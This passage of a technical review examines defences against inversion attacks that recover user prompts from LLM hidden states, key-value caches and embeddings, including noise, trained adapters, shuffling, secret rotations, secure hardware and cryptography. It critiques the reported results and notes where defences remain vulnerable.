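The same amount of distortion can mislead an attacker a little or a lot, depending on its direction. Suppose a layer multiplies the first number in its input by 10 and the second by 0.1. To invert the layer, the attacker divides by the same factors, so an error of 1 in the output becomes an error of 0.1 in the first recovered number but 10 in the second. A user who can tolerate only a small distortion therefore gets the most protection by putting it all in the second number. Random noise falls mostly along other directions. If the layer shrinks only one direction out of 4,096 this much, about 1/64 of the noise's length falls along it.

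Fan and colleagues introduced the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) to measure this effect for each layer:

$$\mathrm{PAF} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_i \left| \frac{\lVert J \rVert_2 \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i + 1}} \right|$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise in the layer's output, and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. The $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $JJ^{\top}$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\delta J^{\top}$ and the matching eigenvector. A high PAF is supposed to mean that a layer resists inversion. Fan and colleagues found low values for activation functions in all four models they measured and concluded that these functions are weak points. Aligning the noise with the most favourable direction raised the PAF for one layer type in Qwen3-0.6B from about 0.9 to 2.43.

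The idea is sound, but the formula doesn't measure it correctly. If a layer multiplies a single number by $J$, an output error of $\delta$ becomes an input error of $\delta/J$, so the true amplification is $1/|J|$. The formula gives $|J|/\sqrt{J^2+1}$, which increases with $J$ when it should decrease. At $J = 0.1$ the true amplification is 10, but the formula gives 0.1.

Fan and colleagues' own test supports this. They predicted that removing a layer with a high PAF would make the attack more successful, but across four models, a layer's PAF correlated negatively with the attack's ROUGE-L after that layer was removed (−0.59 to −0.81). Their conclusion about activation functions is therefore unreliable.

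Their defence, PriPert, doesn't use the PAF formula. It looks for the change $\delta$ to the hidden state that causes the largest error $\Delta$ in the attacker's recovered embeddings:

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_q \le \mu$$

Maximising $\Delta$ is meant to protect the text, and the limit $\mu$ to protect the answer. The user's device treats the server's layers as a black box, so it can't calculate how a change will affect the answer and can only keep the change small.

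The main experiments set $q = 0$, which limits how many values change instead of how far they move. PriPert then sparsifies by choosing values according to their estimated effect on the attacker rather than their size. The printed rule keeps the values with the largest estimated effect, although the objective requires changing them. The table compares PriPert with ordinary sparsification on general questions to Qwen3-0.6B. It gives ActInv's precision in percent, and GPT-4o again scored the answers.

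| Values set to zero | Ordinary, precision | Ordinary, answers | PriPert, precision | PriPert, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7 | 3.13 | 88.6 | 3.22 |
| 50% | 92.9 | 2.36 | 37.3 | 2.92 |
| 70% | 69.6 | 1.84 | 18.0 | 2.63 |
| 90% | 27.8 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 2.34 |

PriPert did better on both measures at every setting. It was less successful on Falcon3-1B, where setting half the values to zero left a precision of 58.5% and lowered the average answer score to 1.19. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, two other search attacks scored 45% and 46% at the same setting, roughly half their scores against ordinary sparsification.

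Fan and colleagues didn't redesign any attack to counter PriPert. They present a theorem stating that the attacker's estimate will have at least a minimum error whatever the attack, and that the token nearest to the estimate will be wrong once $\mu$ is large enough. The first claim holds only if the defence uses its whole budget. The second doesn't follow even then, because the error can point away from the other tokens. For example, if the right token is at 0 and its only neighbour is at 1, an error of −0.6 is more than half the distance between them, but the right token is still the nearest.

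In one example, the protected state still contained the subject of the prompt. The user asked why some people enjoy being scared, for instance by horror movies or roller coasters. With 90% of the values set to zero, ActInv recovered gibberish, but the server's answer still discussed horror movies and roller coasters. The server writes that answer in plain text, so its operator could learn the subject without any attack.

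PriPert takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a consumer graphics card, compared with about 1 second for adding noise, because the device has to compute gradients. Protecting only privacy-sensitive tokens, about 4% of the words in medical questions, reduced the time to 1.2 seconds. But Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to find those tokens. A user would need a local tool, since sending the question to GPT-5 would reveal it.

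### Training adapters against a simulated attacker

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, insert a small trained network, called a privacy adapter, after each of the four layers on the user's device. The aim is to reduce the mutual information between the prompt and the transmitted states, meaning the number of bits that the states reveal about the prompt. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so they train the adapters against a simulated attacker:

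$$\min_G \max_q \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log q(x_j \mid A_j)\Big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$$

The attacker $q$ is trained to identify each token $x_j$ from its protected state $A_j$, and the adapters $G$ are trained to make it fail. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$, measures how badly the full model predicts the next token. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on privacy. The attacker takes three training steps for each adapter step, and the language model's own weights stay fixed.

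Each adapter compresses a state of 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands it again, and the result replaces the original state. A more common design adds a small correction to the state, but this usually maps different states to different outputs, so a capable attacker can undo it. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested adapters of this second kind, the attacker trained alongside them fell to about 50% accuracy, but one trained from scratch recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

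The useful protection comes from the training, as the bottleneck alone provides little. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes 15 bits, and 256 numbers can hold far more than that. With a small privacy weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, a new classifier still recovered 84% to 93% of tokens from Llama 2 7B through this bottleneck. The theoretical limit that Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive from the bottleneck's width is above 100% at this size, so it doesn't restrict how many tokens an attacker could recover.

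These are their results for Llama 2 7B with 256 numbers and $\lambda = 0.5$. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens recovered.

| Text | No defence, new attacker | Adapters, attacker trained alongside | Adapters, new attacker | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical | 88.7 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal | 96.7 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 |

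Noorbakhsh and colleagues' main claim is that their defence lowers an attacker's accuracy to about 51%, which they describe as 37 to 43 points below the accuracy with no defence. When they compare their defence with others, they attribute the 51% to a new attacker, but in their detailed results they attribute it to the attacker that trained alongside the adapters. A new attacker's accuracy fell by 29 to 43 points.

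The paper's threshold for a usable defence, a perplexity below 1,000, is far too generous. On the airline reviews, the adapters nearly tripled perplexity, and Laplace noise did about as well, with an attack accuracy of 64.9% and a perplexity of 75.2. The adapters were clearly better on legal text, where the same noise left an attack accuracy of 85.8% and a perplexity of 17.4.

The adapters run quickly, adding 5.6% to 8.4% to the total delay when the user's side ran on a small Nvidia Jetson board. Training them is harder because it requires passing gradients back through the server's layers. A user could do this with an open-weight model, but for a private model the provider would have to do it or help.

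### What half the tokens can reveal

An attacker who recovers half the tokens may still learn what a message is about. In one airline review, the attack recovered about 59% of the tokens, including the airline's name and the praise for its food and staff, but got the route wrong. In a legal text, it missed the applicant's birth year and home city.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the adapters mainly hide sensitive words. They count 118 common words and punctuation marks as common tokens and all others as sensitive. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a bottleneck of 512 numbers, they report that attackers recovered 88% to 99% of common tokens and 54% to 58% of sensitive ones. But their main results list an overall accuracy of 23% to 45% for the same settings, which is impossible if attackers recovered more than half of the tokens in each group.

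Their count of protected words is also too favourable. In a medical question recovered at $\lambda = 0.3$, they count "Gangrene" as protected because the attack produced "gangrene" in lower case, and "patients" because it produced "individuals". Anyone reading the recovered question would know what the user had asked.

When the adapters do hide a medical term from the attack, the model may be unable to recognise it too, as happens with strong noise. In another question, the attack turned "SSRI", a class of antidepressants, into "TLRI". Average perplexity is a poor test of whether the server's layers can still identify the drug, because most tokens in a text don't name it.

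### Protecting the prompt and the answer together

Gu and colleagues designed ADMI for a user who runs the first and last layers and fine-tunes the model with the provider. Their PIDI attack relies on the user's layers staying close to the public versions, so ADMI moves those layers further away.

In the first of two training stages, the user trains the first and last layers while the provider's layers stay fixed. The provider runs its layers forward but receives no gradients. Instead, the gradients pass from the last layers to the first through an adapter on the user's side. The training objective also rewards the last layers for producing outputs that differ from those of their public version, so that a provider who applies the public version gets the wrong answer.

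In the second stage, the user and provider train the whole model together. The user adds a bottleneck that converts each hidden state into means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, draws random numbers from those distributions, and sends a state computed from them. The penalty for each prompt is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

A value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, because it is pure noise that reveals nothing about the prompt. A value with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of about 6.3. The model therefore learns to send precise information only where it helps with the task. The adapter keeps information from the undistorted state on the user's device and uses it to correct the server's output.

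On financial questions, ADMI reduced PIDI's average BLEU for prompts and answers from 0.87–0.89 to below 0.02 on all three models. DualGuard, an earlier defence for both ends of the model, left it between 0.30 and 0.57. With ADMI, answer quality, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell by 2% to 8%. ADMI allowed the least recovery in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Its protection was weakest on general instructions to Qwen2.5-7B, where BLEU was still 0.27. Answer quality fell most, by about 30%, on the same dataset with a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

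These results are promising, but Gu and colleagues don't describe an attack redesigned for ADMI. PIDI starts from the public weights, and ADMI trains the model specifically to make those weights misleading. A provider that obtained enough matched texts and states from the protected system could train an inversion model without using the public weights. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMI adds computation, which could be a problem for services that need fast replies.

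### Correcting noise on the user's device

Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, also use private information on the user's device to repair the server's work. The device looks up the input embeddings, adds distance-based differential privacy noise and sends them to the server. The server returns hidden states from several of its layers. A small network on the device combines these with the clean embeddings:

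$$Z_i = g_i A_{i-1} + (1-g_i) H_i, \qquad A_i = A_{i-1} + T_i(Z_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is a compressed state from the server, $A_{i-1}$ is the correction network's previous output, and $T_i$ is a small transformer layer. The learned gate $g_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each source contributes. The first input, $A_{-1}$, is a compressed copy of the clean embeddings.

The method is needed because noise can grow as it passes through the model. In an experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, the correction reduced the mean squared error in the final hidden state from 14.69 to 8.31. Sending only the most useful layers also reduced traffic from 10.5 to 1.5 mebibytes per training batch on news articles.

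The correction improves usefulness but not privacy. At the strongest noise setting, it raised the AUC for classifying financial text from 0.60 with noise alone to 0.86, and for news articles from 0.65 to 0.73 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). The server receives the same noisy embeddings with or without the correction, so an inversion attack should recover the same amount of text. The attack recovered about 1% to 3% of tokens with the strongest noise and 11% to 18% with the weakest.

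That attack picked the token nearest to each noisy embedding. A stronger attacker would also use the surrounding words. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a tweet author's age and education. They report that HiddenEcho resisted this better than noise alone, which is hard to explain if the attacker saw the same embeddings.

### Training, computation and adaptive attacks

| Defence | Who trains it | What the user runs | Adaptive attack tested |
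|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine transform | No training reported | Layers up to the cut, then the transforms | None reported |
| PriPert | Nobody | First five layers in the tests, and gradients through them | None designed for PriPert |
| Privacy adapters | Someone who can run and differentiate the whole model | First four layers and four adapters | Classifier retrained on protected states |
| ADMI | User and provider together | First and last layers, bottleneck and adapter | None described in the main tests |
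| HiddenEcho | User and provider together | Embedding lookup, noise and correction network | Attribute classifier trained on noisy embeddings |

The test of the privacy adapters was the most convincing, but even that attacker classified each state separately. A token-by-token search would be a stronger test of the first three defences, but none of these studies ran one against them. An attacker with the weights can compute the hidden state for each possible token, apply the defence to it and look for a match. For the cosine transform, the attacker would also need the saved matrices or enough known texts to estimate them. Against PriPert, the attacker could compare only the surviving values, as with ordinary sparsification.

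Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume the attacker has the adapters' weights, so the attacker could search for the text by running every guess through the adapters. The search would fail only where different tokens produced states too close to tell apart. Training may have made the states that close for some tokens, but a classifier's 54% accuracy doesn't establish this. ADMI is harder to attack this way because its bottleneck adds randomness and the provider lacks the user's fine-tuned weights, so its protection depends partly on keeping those weights secret.

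## Defence by shuffling, secret matrices, cryptography and secure hardware

Noise, sparsification and trained adapters hide a prompt by removing information from the hidden states, which usually makes the server's answers worse. Other defences aim to keep the answers intact. Some disguise the states in a way the user can reverse. Others divide the computation among several parties, encrypt it, or run it on hardware the operator can't inspect.

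### Why a model can compute on shuffled vectors

Most of the work in a transformer consists of dot products, and a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With the state (2, 5, 1) and the weights (10, 1, 100), the result is 20 + 5 + 100 = 125. If the user shuffles the state to (1, 2, 5) and someone shuffles the weights the same way, to (100, 10, 1), the result is 100 + 20 + 5, which is still 125. For a whole weight matrix $W$ and a permutation matrix $\pi$,

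$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W) = xW$$

Activation functions work on each number separately, so shuffling their inputs shuffles their outputs in the same way. A server can therefore run an entire model on shuffled states if it has matching shuffled weights.

Three schemes from 2024 rely on this property. In STIP, the user sends shuffled embeddings to a server that holds shuffled weights. PermLLM and Centaur use cryptography for some of the computation, but they reveal shuffled states to one of the parties to save time on the non-linear steps. PermLLM also shuffles the order of the tokens. All three papers argue that nobody could find the right permutation by trial and error. A state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! possible orders, a figure with about 13,000 digits.

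### Why counting permutations was misleading

An attacker can compare shuffled vectors without finding the permutation, because shuffling changes only the order of the numbers. For example, (2, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 2) both become (1, 2, 5) when sorted. Thomas and colleagues extended their vocabulary-matching attack by sorting both the observed state and the state for each guess before comparing them.

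Shuffling the tokens doesn't hide their order either. In a decoder-only model, exactly one state depends on a single token, exactly one depends on that token and the next, and so on, so the attacker can compare each guess with all the remaining states. The attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts exactly against both kinds of shuffling at once, depending on the model and layer.

The STIP and Centaur papers also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Under this theorem, a vector is on average less correlated with a shuffled random transformation of itself than with a random projection of itself onto a single number. The papers infer from this that shuffled states reveal very little. Thomas and colleagues reply that one number can be enough to tell candidate tokens apart, since every token can still produce a different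 output when the average correlation is low.

If the model's weights are public, an attacker can also find the permutation directly. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that anyone who has both $W$ and $\pi^{\top}W$ can solve for $\pi$ by comparing them.

Glide-reflection, another disguise for embeddings, failed in a similar way. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, recovered 100% of the text from the disguised vectors. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, explain that the attack exploited differences between neighbouring numbers in the embedding, which the disguise left unchanged.

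### Shuffled key-value caches

KV-Cloak, a defence for stored key-value caches, divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and shuffles the rows of each block into a new order. Sixteen rows have about 21 trillion possible orders. KV-Cloak also applies secret matrices to the rows and columns, and adds a secret marker to one row so that the owner can undo the shuffle.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Shuffling Fails* that an attacker can make almost all of those orders equivalent by submitting a prompt that repeats one token. All the rows in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position, which leaves 16 distinguishable versions of the block. The differences between these versions reveal the secret matrices, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's requests.

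The attack recovered every token from 3,000 real user prompts on eleven models. (The abstract gives nine, but the results list eleven.) It didn't recover the order of tokens within a block. When a language model was used to reorder the tokens, 28.6% ended up in the right position and only one of 602 prompts was entirely right. But an attacker may not need the order. In a test with a known message template and 100 candidate passwords, card numbers, names or similar details, the recovered tokens were enough to identify the right candidate 97.5% of the time.

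The attacker must be able to read the stored cache and send requests that KV-Cloak protects with the same secrets it uses for the victim's requests. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services meet these conditions. When they changed the secrets without repeating the attacker's preparation, recovery fell to 0.4%.

VeilKV is a proposed system that replaces the disguise with standard authenticated encryption. It took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compared with about 33 milliseconds for KV-Cloak. VeilKV protects the cache from whoever stores it, but it doesn't protect the user from the operator of the machine that runs the model, because that machine still has to decrypt the cache.

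### Rotating the hidden states

A secret rotation is harder to undo than a shuffle because it mixes the numbers in a vector together, so sorting no longer helps. Yukhimchuk and colleagues use secret orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect vectors but preserve their lengths and the angles between them. If $U$ and $O$ are two such matrices, the user sends $xU^{\top}$ instead of $x$ and uploads the weights as $OWU^{\top}$. The server then computes

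$$(xU^{\top})(OWU^{\top})^{\top} = xW^{\top}O^{\top}$$

which is the correct result in rotated form. (Here the layer multiplies by $W^{\top}$, a common convention in software.)

Standard transformers rescale each number in a state separately, which is incompatible with the rotation. The modified model, ConjFormer, instead uses one multiplier for the whole state. When Yukhimchuk and colleagues trained models from scratch with this change, perplexity rose by 0.1% to 2%.

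The user keeps the embedding table and output head, so the server receives neither the prompt nor the answer as text. The user must also fine-tune the model privately before uploading it. Otherwise, an attacker could identify nearly every token by comparing the length of its vector with the lengths in the public embedding table.

After fine-tuning, the strongest attack tested tried to align the uploaded weights with the public ones, and its ten best guesses included the correct token at most 1.3% of the time. On the same models without rotation, a nearest-neighbour lookup had the correct token in its top ten more than 35% of the time. The lookup is a weak baseline, since token-by-token searches recover almost all prompts from undefended hidden states.

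Reusing the secret matrices is the larger concern. In a Llama model, the same token always gives the same rotated input vector, so an operator can see where tokens repeat and how often. The operator can also see the attention scores. If the operator knows part of a prompt, such as a fixed instruction at the start, it can match those tokens to their rotated vectors and use the pairs to estimate the rotation. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that known text or a reused key may allow stronger attacks than the ones they ran.

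### Changing the model and the text together

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the data and the model's weights together, so that the two changes largely cancel out. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 attack.

In AloePri, the user secretly renumbers the vocabulary, so that "asthma" might become "violin", and rearranges the embedding table and output head to match. Anyone with the public weights could reverse the renumbering by comparing them with the rearranged ones, so the user also adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret matrices. The server runs ordinary inference software on meaningless text and returns a meaningless answer, which the user translates back.

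The next table shows how well AloePri preserved accuracy on the MMLU exam, and what share of tokens an attack recovered by matching the two sets of weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671 billion parameters | 91.7 | 90.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9 | 63.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.6 | 86.2 | 19.6 |
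| Qwen3-14B | 87.6 | 84.6 | 25.1 |

The headline claim of less than 5% recovery applies to the DeepSeek model, but two of the Qwen3 models leaked far more. Accuracy fell by about three points or less on most tests, though a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost seven points on questions about everyday physics.

Lin and colleagues also prove a privacy limit based on a variant of differential privacy. Unless the user makes additional random changes to the prompt, the limit is proportional to the vocabulary size, which is about 150,000 for the Qwen models. The attack results are therefore more informative than the theorem.

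AloePri amounts to a substitution cipher on tokens, which makes it vulnerable to frequency analysis. When the attacker had text from the same medical collection as the victim's, the correct token was among the attacker's 100 best guesses 16.5% of the time. An attacker who knows the wording of one prompt also learns the substitutes for all its tokens, and those substitutes stay valid until the user uploads a newly disguised model.

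AloePri runs about as fast as ordinary inference but, like ConjFormer, it needs a separate copy of the model on the server for each secret key. For a 671-billion-parameter model, that is practical for a large company but not for an individual.

### Dividing the tokens among several parties

Thomas and colleagues published their attack together with a defence, Cascade, which splits the states between machines so that none has them all. Most steps in a transformer layer treat each token separately, so each machine can run them on the tokens it holds. Attention compares tokens with one another, so Cascade assigns it to a second set of machines, each of which receives the queries from one group of tokens and the keys and values from another. The first machines then combine the partial results with the right weights, so the model's output doesn't change.

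The protection comes from the gaps between the tokens that a machine holds. A later state still depends on all the earlier tokens, but the attacker has to guess every token in the gap at once. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues calculate in *Cascade* that a search across five tokens with Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 could take about $10^{27}$ trials.

A trained attack doesn't need to search, so they also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to fill in the missing tokens from states after the first layer. This attack's ROUGE-L was 0.70 when four machines held single tokens in turn, and 0.22 when eight machines held runs of eight tokens. They don't claim provable security.

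Runs of eight tokens can also expose private details. The first layer's input is the embeddings, so each machine can read its own tokens directly. "Anna has asthma" is about four tokens long and could easily fall within one run. A low average score for the missing words therefore doesn't show that such a detail stayed private.

Cascade also depends on the machines' operators not colluding. If they all pool their states, they have the complete matrix and can run the original attack. Renting every machine from one cloud company would therefore give little protection against that company. As described, a version with eight groups of tokens has 8 token-processing roles and 64 attention roles. The speed test used 18 machines, so some must have performed several roles that a private deployment might have to keep apart. Splitting each group into four, which gave better protection in the security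 tests, would increase the attention roles to 1,024.

In that test, Cascade took 1.58 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Large, compared with 0.27 seconds for the unprotected model and 73.72 for Puma, a cryptographic system. It sent 0.2 gigabytes of data, while Puma sent 27. BERT-Large is tiny by current standards, so these times don't show how Cascade would perform on a modern chat model.

### Cryptographic inference

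In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the input. A common method is secret sharing. To hide the number 7, the user might give 23 to one party and −16 to another, with the first number chosen at random. If each party multiplies its share by 3, the results are 69 and −48, which add up to the correct answer, 21. Neither party learns anything from its own share, but two parties that collude can add their shares and recover the 7. Additions and multiplications by known numbers are fast, whereas softmax and activation functions require many rounds of messages or approximations that can slightly change the output. According to Thomas and colleagues, Puma takes about 55 minutes to process a 128-token prompt once with Llama2-7B.

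Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers, so it doesn't need several parties that don't collude. The user encrypts the input, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted values without being able to read them, and the user decrypts the result. However, each operation is much slower than on ordinary numbers, and non-linear functions again need special treatment. Lin and colleagues report that BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, takes about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than 13 hours. These methods offer the strongest guarantees against inversion, but they are too slow for a chat service.

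### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read. The processor isolates and encrypts its memory. Before sending anything, the user can ask for remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The user checks this against the fingerprint of a version they trust. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out confidential virtual machines of this kind with graphics cards.

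Running the whole model inside such an environment protects both the prompt and the answer without changing the output, but it reduces throughput. Lin and colleagues cite a system, PipeLLM, that keeps this loss below 20% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. The approach also requires graphics cards with the right security features, and many data centres still use older cards that lack them.

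The user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the attestation system and the approved software. The guarantees in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) don't cover physical attacks, compromised supply chains, side channels (indirect clues such as timing) or a cloud provider that actively breaks the protocol. These exclusions could matter to someone worried about a determined provider with physical access to the machines.

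### Sending masked work to ordinary graphics cards

Secure hardware is scarce, so some designs keep the readable hidden states inside it and send only the large matrix multiplications to ordinary GPUs. They must disguise the states before sending them out. A fixed secret permutation fails here, as it does in STIP, because an attacker can compare the shuffled weights with the public ones.

Belikov and Fedotov leave the weights unchanged and mix the tokens together instead. Their protocol, GELO, puts a batch of states in the rows of a matrix $H$, multiplies it by a new secret matrix $A$, and sends $AH$ to the ordinary card. The card multiplies by $W$, and the secure hardware undoes the mixing:

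$$A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$$

If two tokens have the states (1, 2) and (3, 1), the secure hardware might send their sum, (4, 3), and their difference, (−2, 1). The matrix changes with every batch, so an attacker can't combine clues from many batches to work it out.

GELO needs extra protection against its main threat, blind source separation, a family of methods that can, for example, separate overlapping voices in a recording. With weak random rows added to each batch of 256 tokens or more, the best-recovered 5% of states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or higher with the true ones. When the added rows were ten times as long as ordinary states and made up 5% of the batch, the similarity fell below 0.28. In another test, a 60-million-parameter transformer was used to identify which texts from its training pool were in a batch. It assigned 83% of its probability to the right texts with weak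 protection and 7% with strong protection, where chance was 6%.

In a small benchmark, the mixing itself added 20% to 33% to the time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. A working prototype that offloaded work to three helper cards was 5.5 times slower than running the model locally without them, processing 669 tokens a second instead of 3,679. Nearly all the extra time was spent moving data, and better engineering could reduce it.

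Talaria, the design that Huang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, also hides the provider's weights from the user. A confidential virtual machine handles the prompt, attention, caches and choice of output tokens, while ordinary cards perform the multiplications by $W$. Before sending a state $E$, the secure machine adds a random mask $M$. The card returns $EW + MW$, and the secure machine has to subtract $MW$ without knowing $W$. It can do this because it builds every mask from a fixed public matrix $B$:

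$$M = RB, \qquad MW = R(BW)$$

Here $R$ is secret and new for each step, and the card computes $BW$ once in advance.

In the tests, Talaria's output was identical to the original model's. Luo and colleagues' classifier recovered an average of 1.34% of prompt tokens with Talaria and 97.56% without protection. The results for answers were similar. Talaria was also faster than two other designs that use confidential machines.

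The low recovery rate may overstate the protection. To hide $W$ from the user, $B$ must have fewer rows than a state has numbers, so the mask can't cover every direction. If $B$ had 4,000 rows and the state had 4,096 numbers, 96 independent combinations of those numbers would reach the cloud unmasked. The cloud knows $B$, so it can identify these combinations, and it has the weights, so it could compute their values for each possible token. Adding rows to $B$ would expose fewer combinations, but removing the mask would take the secure machine more computation, up to as much as the original multiplication. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and test its effect experimentally, but their proof of confidentiality assumes that the mask covers every direction. A search that compares only the unmasked combinations would be a stronger test than a trained classifier.

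*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies a closely related flaw in other designs. Working out the effect of truly random noise takes a lot of computation, so the secure hardware prepares a few secret noise vectors at the start and combines them in new random proportions each time. The result looks random but always stays within the same small set of directions, which an attacker can exploit.

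### Protecting a vector database

A vector database has to compare text embeddings quickly, so the owner usually can't keep them under ordinary encryption during a search. Encryption on disk protects against stolen drives, but not against the host running the search.

Access controls can limit who reads the raw vectors. Many applications need only the names of the matching documents, so the database doesn't have to return the vectors. The owner can also store passages and vectors with separate companies, but this helps only if the company with the vectors can't invert them. Retention limits reduce how much a thief can take. They should cover backups and search query logs too, since a query's vector can reveal as much as a document's. None of these measures makes a vector harder to invert once someone has it.

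Secret transformations of embeddings offer limited protection. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that multiplying every embedding by a secret number has no effect on an attacker who rescales the vectors to length one. A secret rotation would preserve search results exactly, but it would also preserve the distances between the embeddings. The vec2vec attack uses such patterns to translate vectors from an unknown model, so a rotated database might still be vulnerable.

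SHAQ, a method by Feng and colleagues, replaces the document's embedding with embeddings of questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions. SHAQ then groups similar questions, picks one from each group at random, and stores the embeddings of the chosen questions in shuffled order. A separate list links each question to its document. When a user's query is close to a stored question, the system retrieves the linked document.

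Vec2text recovered text with an average ROUGE-1 of 0.27 against the original documents. An attacker who knew the method and its settings reached 0.34. Search quality stayed close to that of an undefended system. However, a trusted language model has to process every document once, and the database stores several vectors per document.

ROUGE-1 may understate the leak. For a record stating that Anna has asthma, the language model could write "Does Anna have asthma?", and an attacker who recovered that question would learn nearly everything in the record. A better test would check whether the recovered questions reveal names, diagnoses and other sensitive details. The owner could remove such details from the questions, but this would make searches that depend on them less accurate.

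### How the defences compare

| Defence | Guarantee | Main assumption | Effect on output | Cost | Known breaks or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled states (STIP, PermLLM, Centaur) | None that holds | Nobody can undo the shuffle | Little or none | Low for STIP, heavy network traffic for the others | At least 97.6% of prompts recovered exactly |
| KV-Cloak | None that holds if secrets are reused | Attackers can't submit text under the same secrets | None intended | About 33 ms per cache | All tokens recovered, without their order |
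| VeilKV | Standard encryption in storage | Keys stay secret and the model's machine is trusted | None | 103 to 555 ms per cache | None reported |
| ConjFormer | None formal | Secret rotation, private fine-tuning | Perplexity up to 2% higher | One model copy per key | Nearly all tokens identifiable without fine-tuning |
| AloePri | Loose privacy limit | Secret renumbering, little known text | Usually up to 3 points less accurate, 7 at worst | One model copy per key | Up to 25% of tokens recovered |
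| Cascade | None formal | Operators don't collude | None | 6 to 8 times slower on BERT, many machines | Collusion, readable fragments |
| Secure multi-party computation | Mathematical proof | Parties don't collude | Small changes if it uses approximations | About 55 minutes per 128-token pass | Collusion |
| Homomorphic encryption | Mathematical proof | The encryption is sound | Small changes if it uses approximations | About 8 minutes per token in a mixed system | None reported |
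| Whole model in secure hardware | Isolation by the hardware | Trust in the maker and the approved software | None | Under 20% less throughput in one system | Side channels and physical attacks not covered |
| GELO | None formal | Secure hardware, strong added rows | None at full precision | 5.5 times slower in a prototype | Partial recovery with weak added rows |
| Talaria | Proof for a complete mask only | Secure hardware, provider follows the protocol | None | Lower delay than two similar designs | Some directions stay unmasked |
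| SHAQ | None formal | Questions don't contain the secret | Similar search quality | A language model reads every document | ROUGE-1 of 0.34 for an informed attacker |
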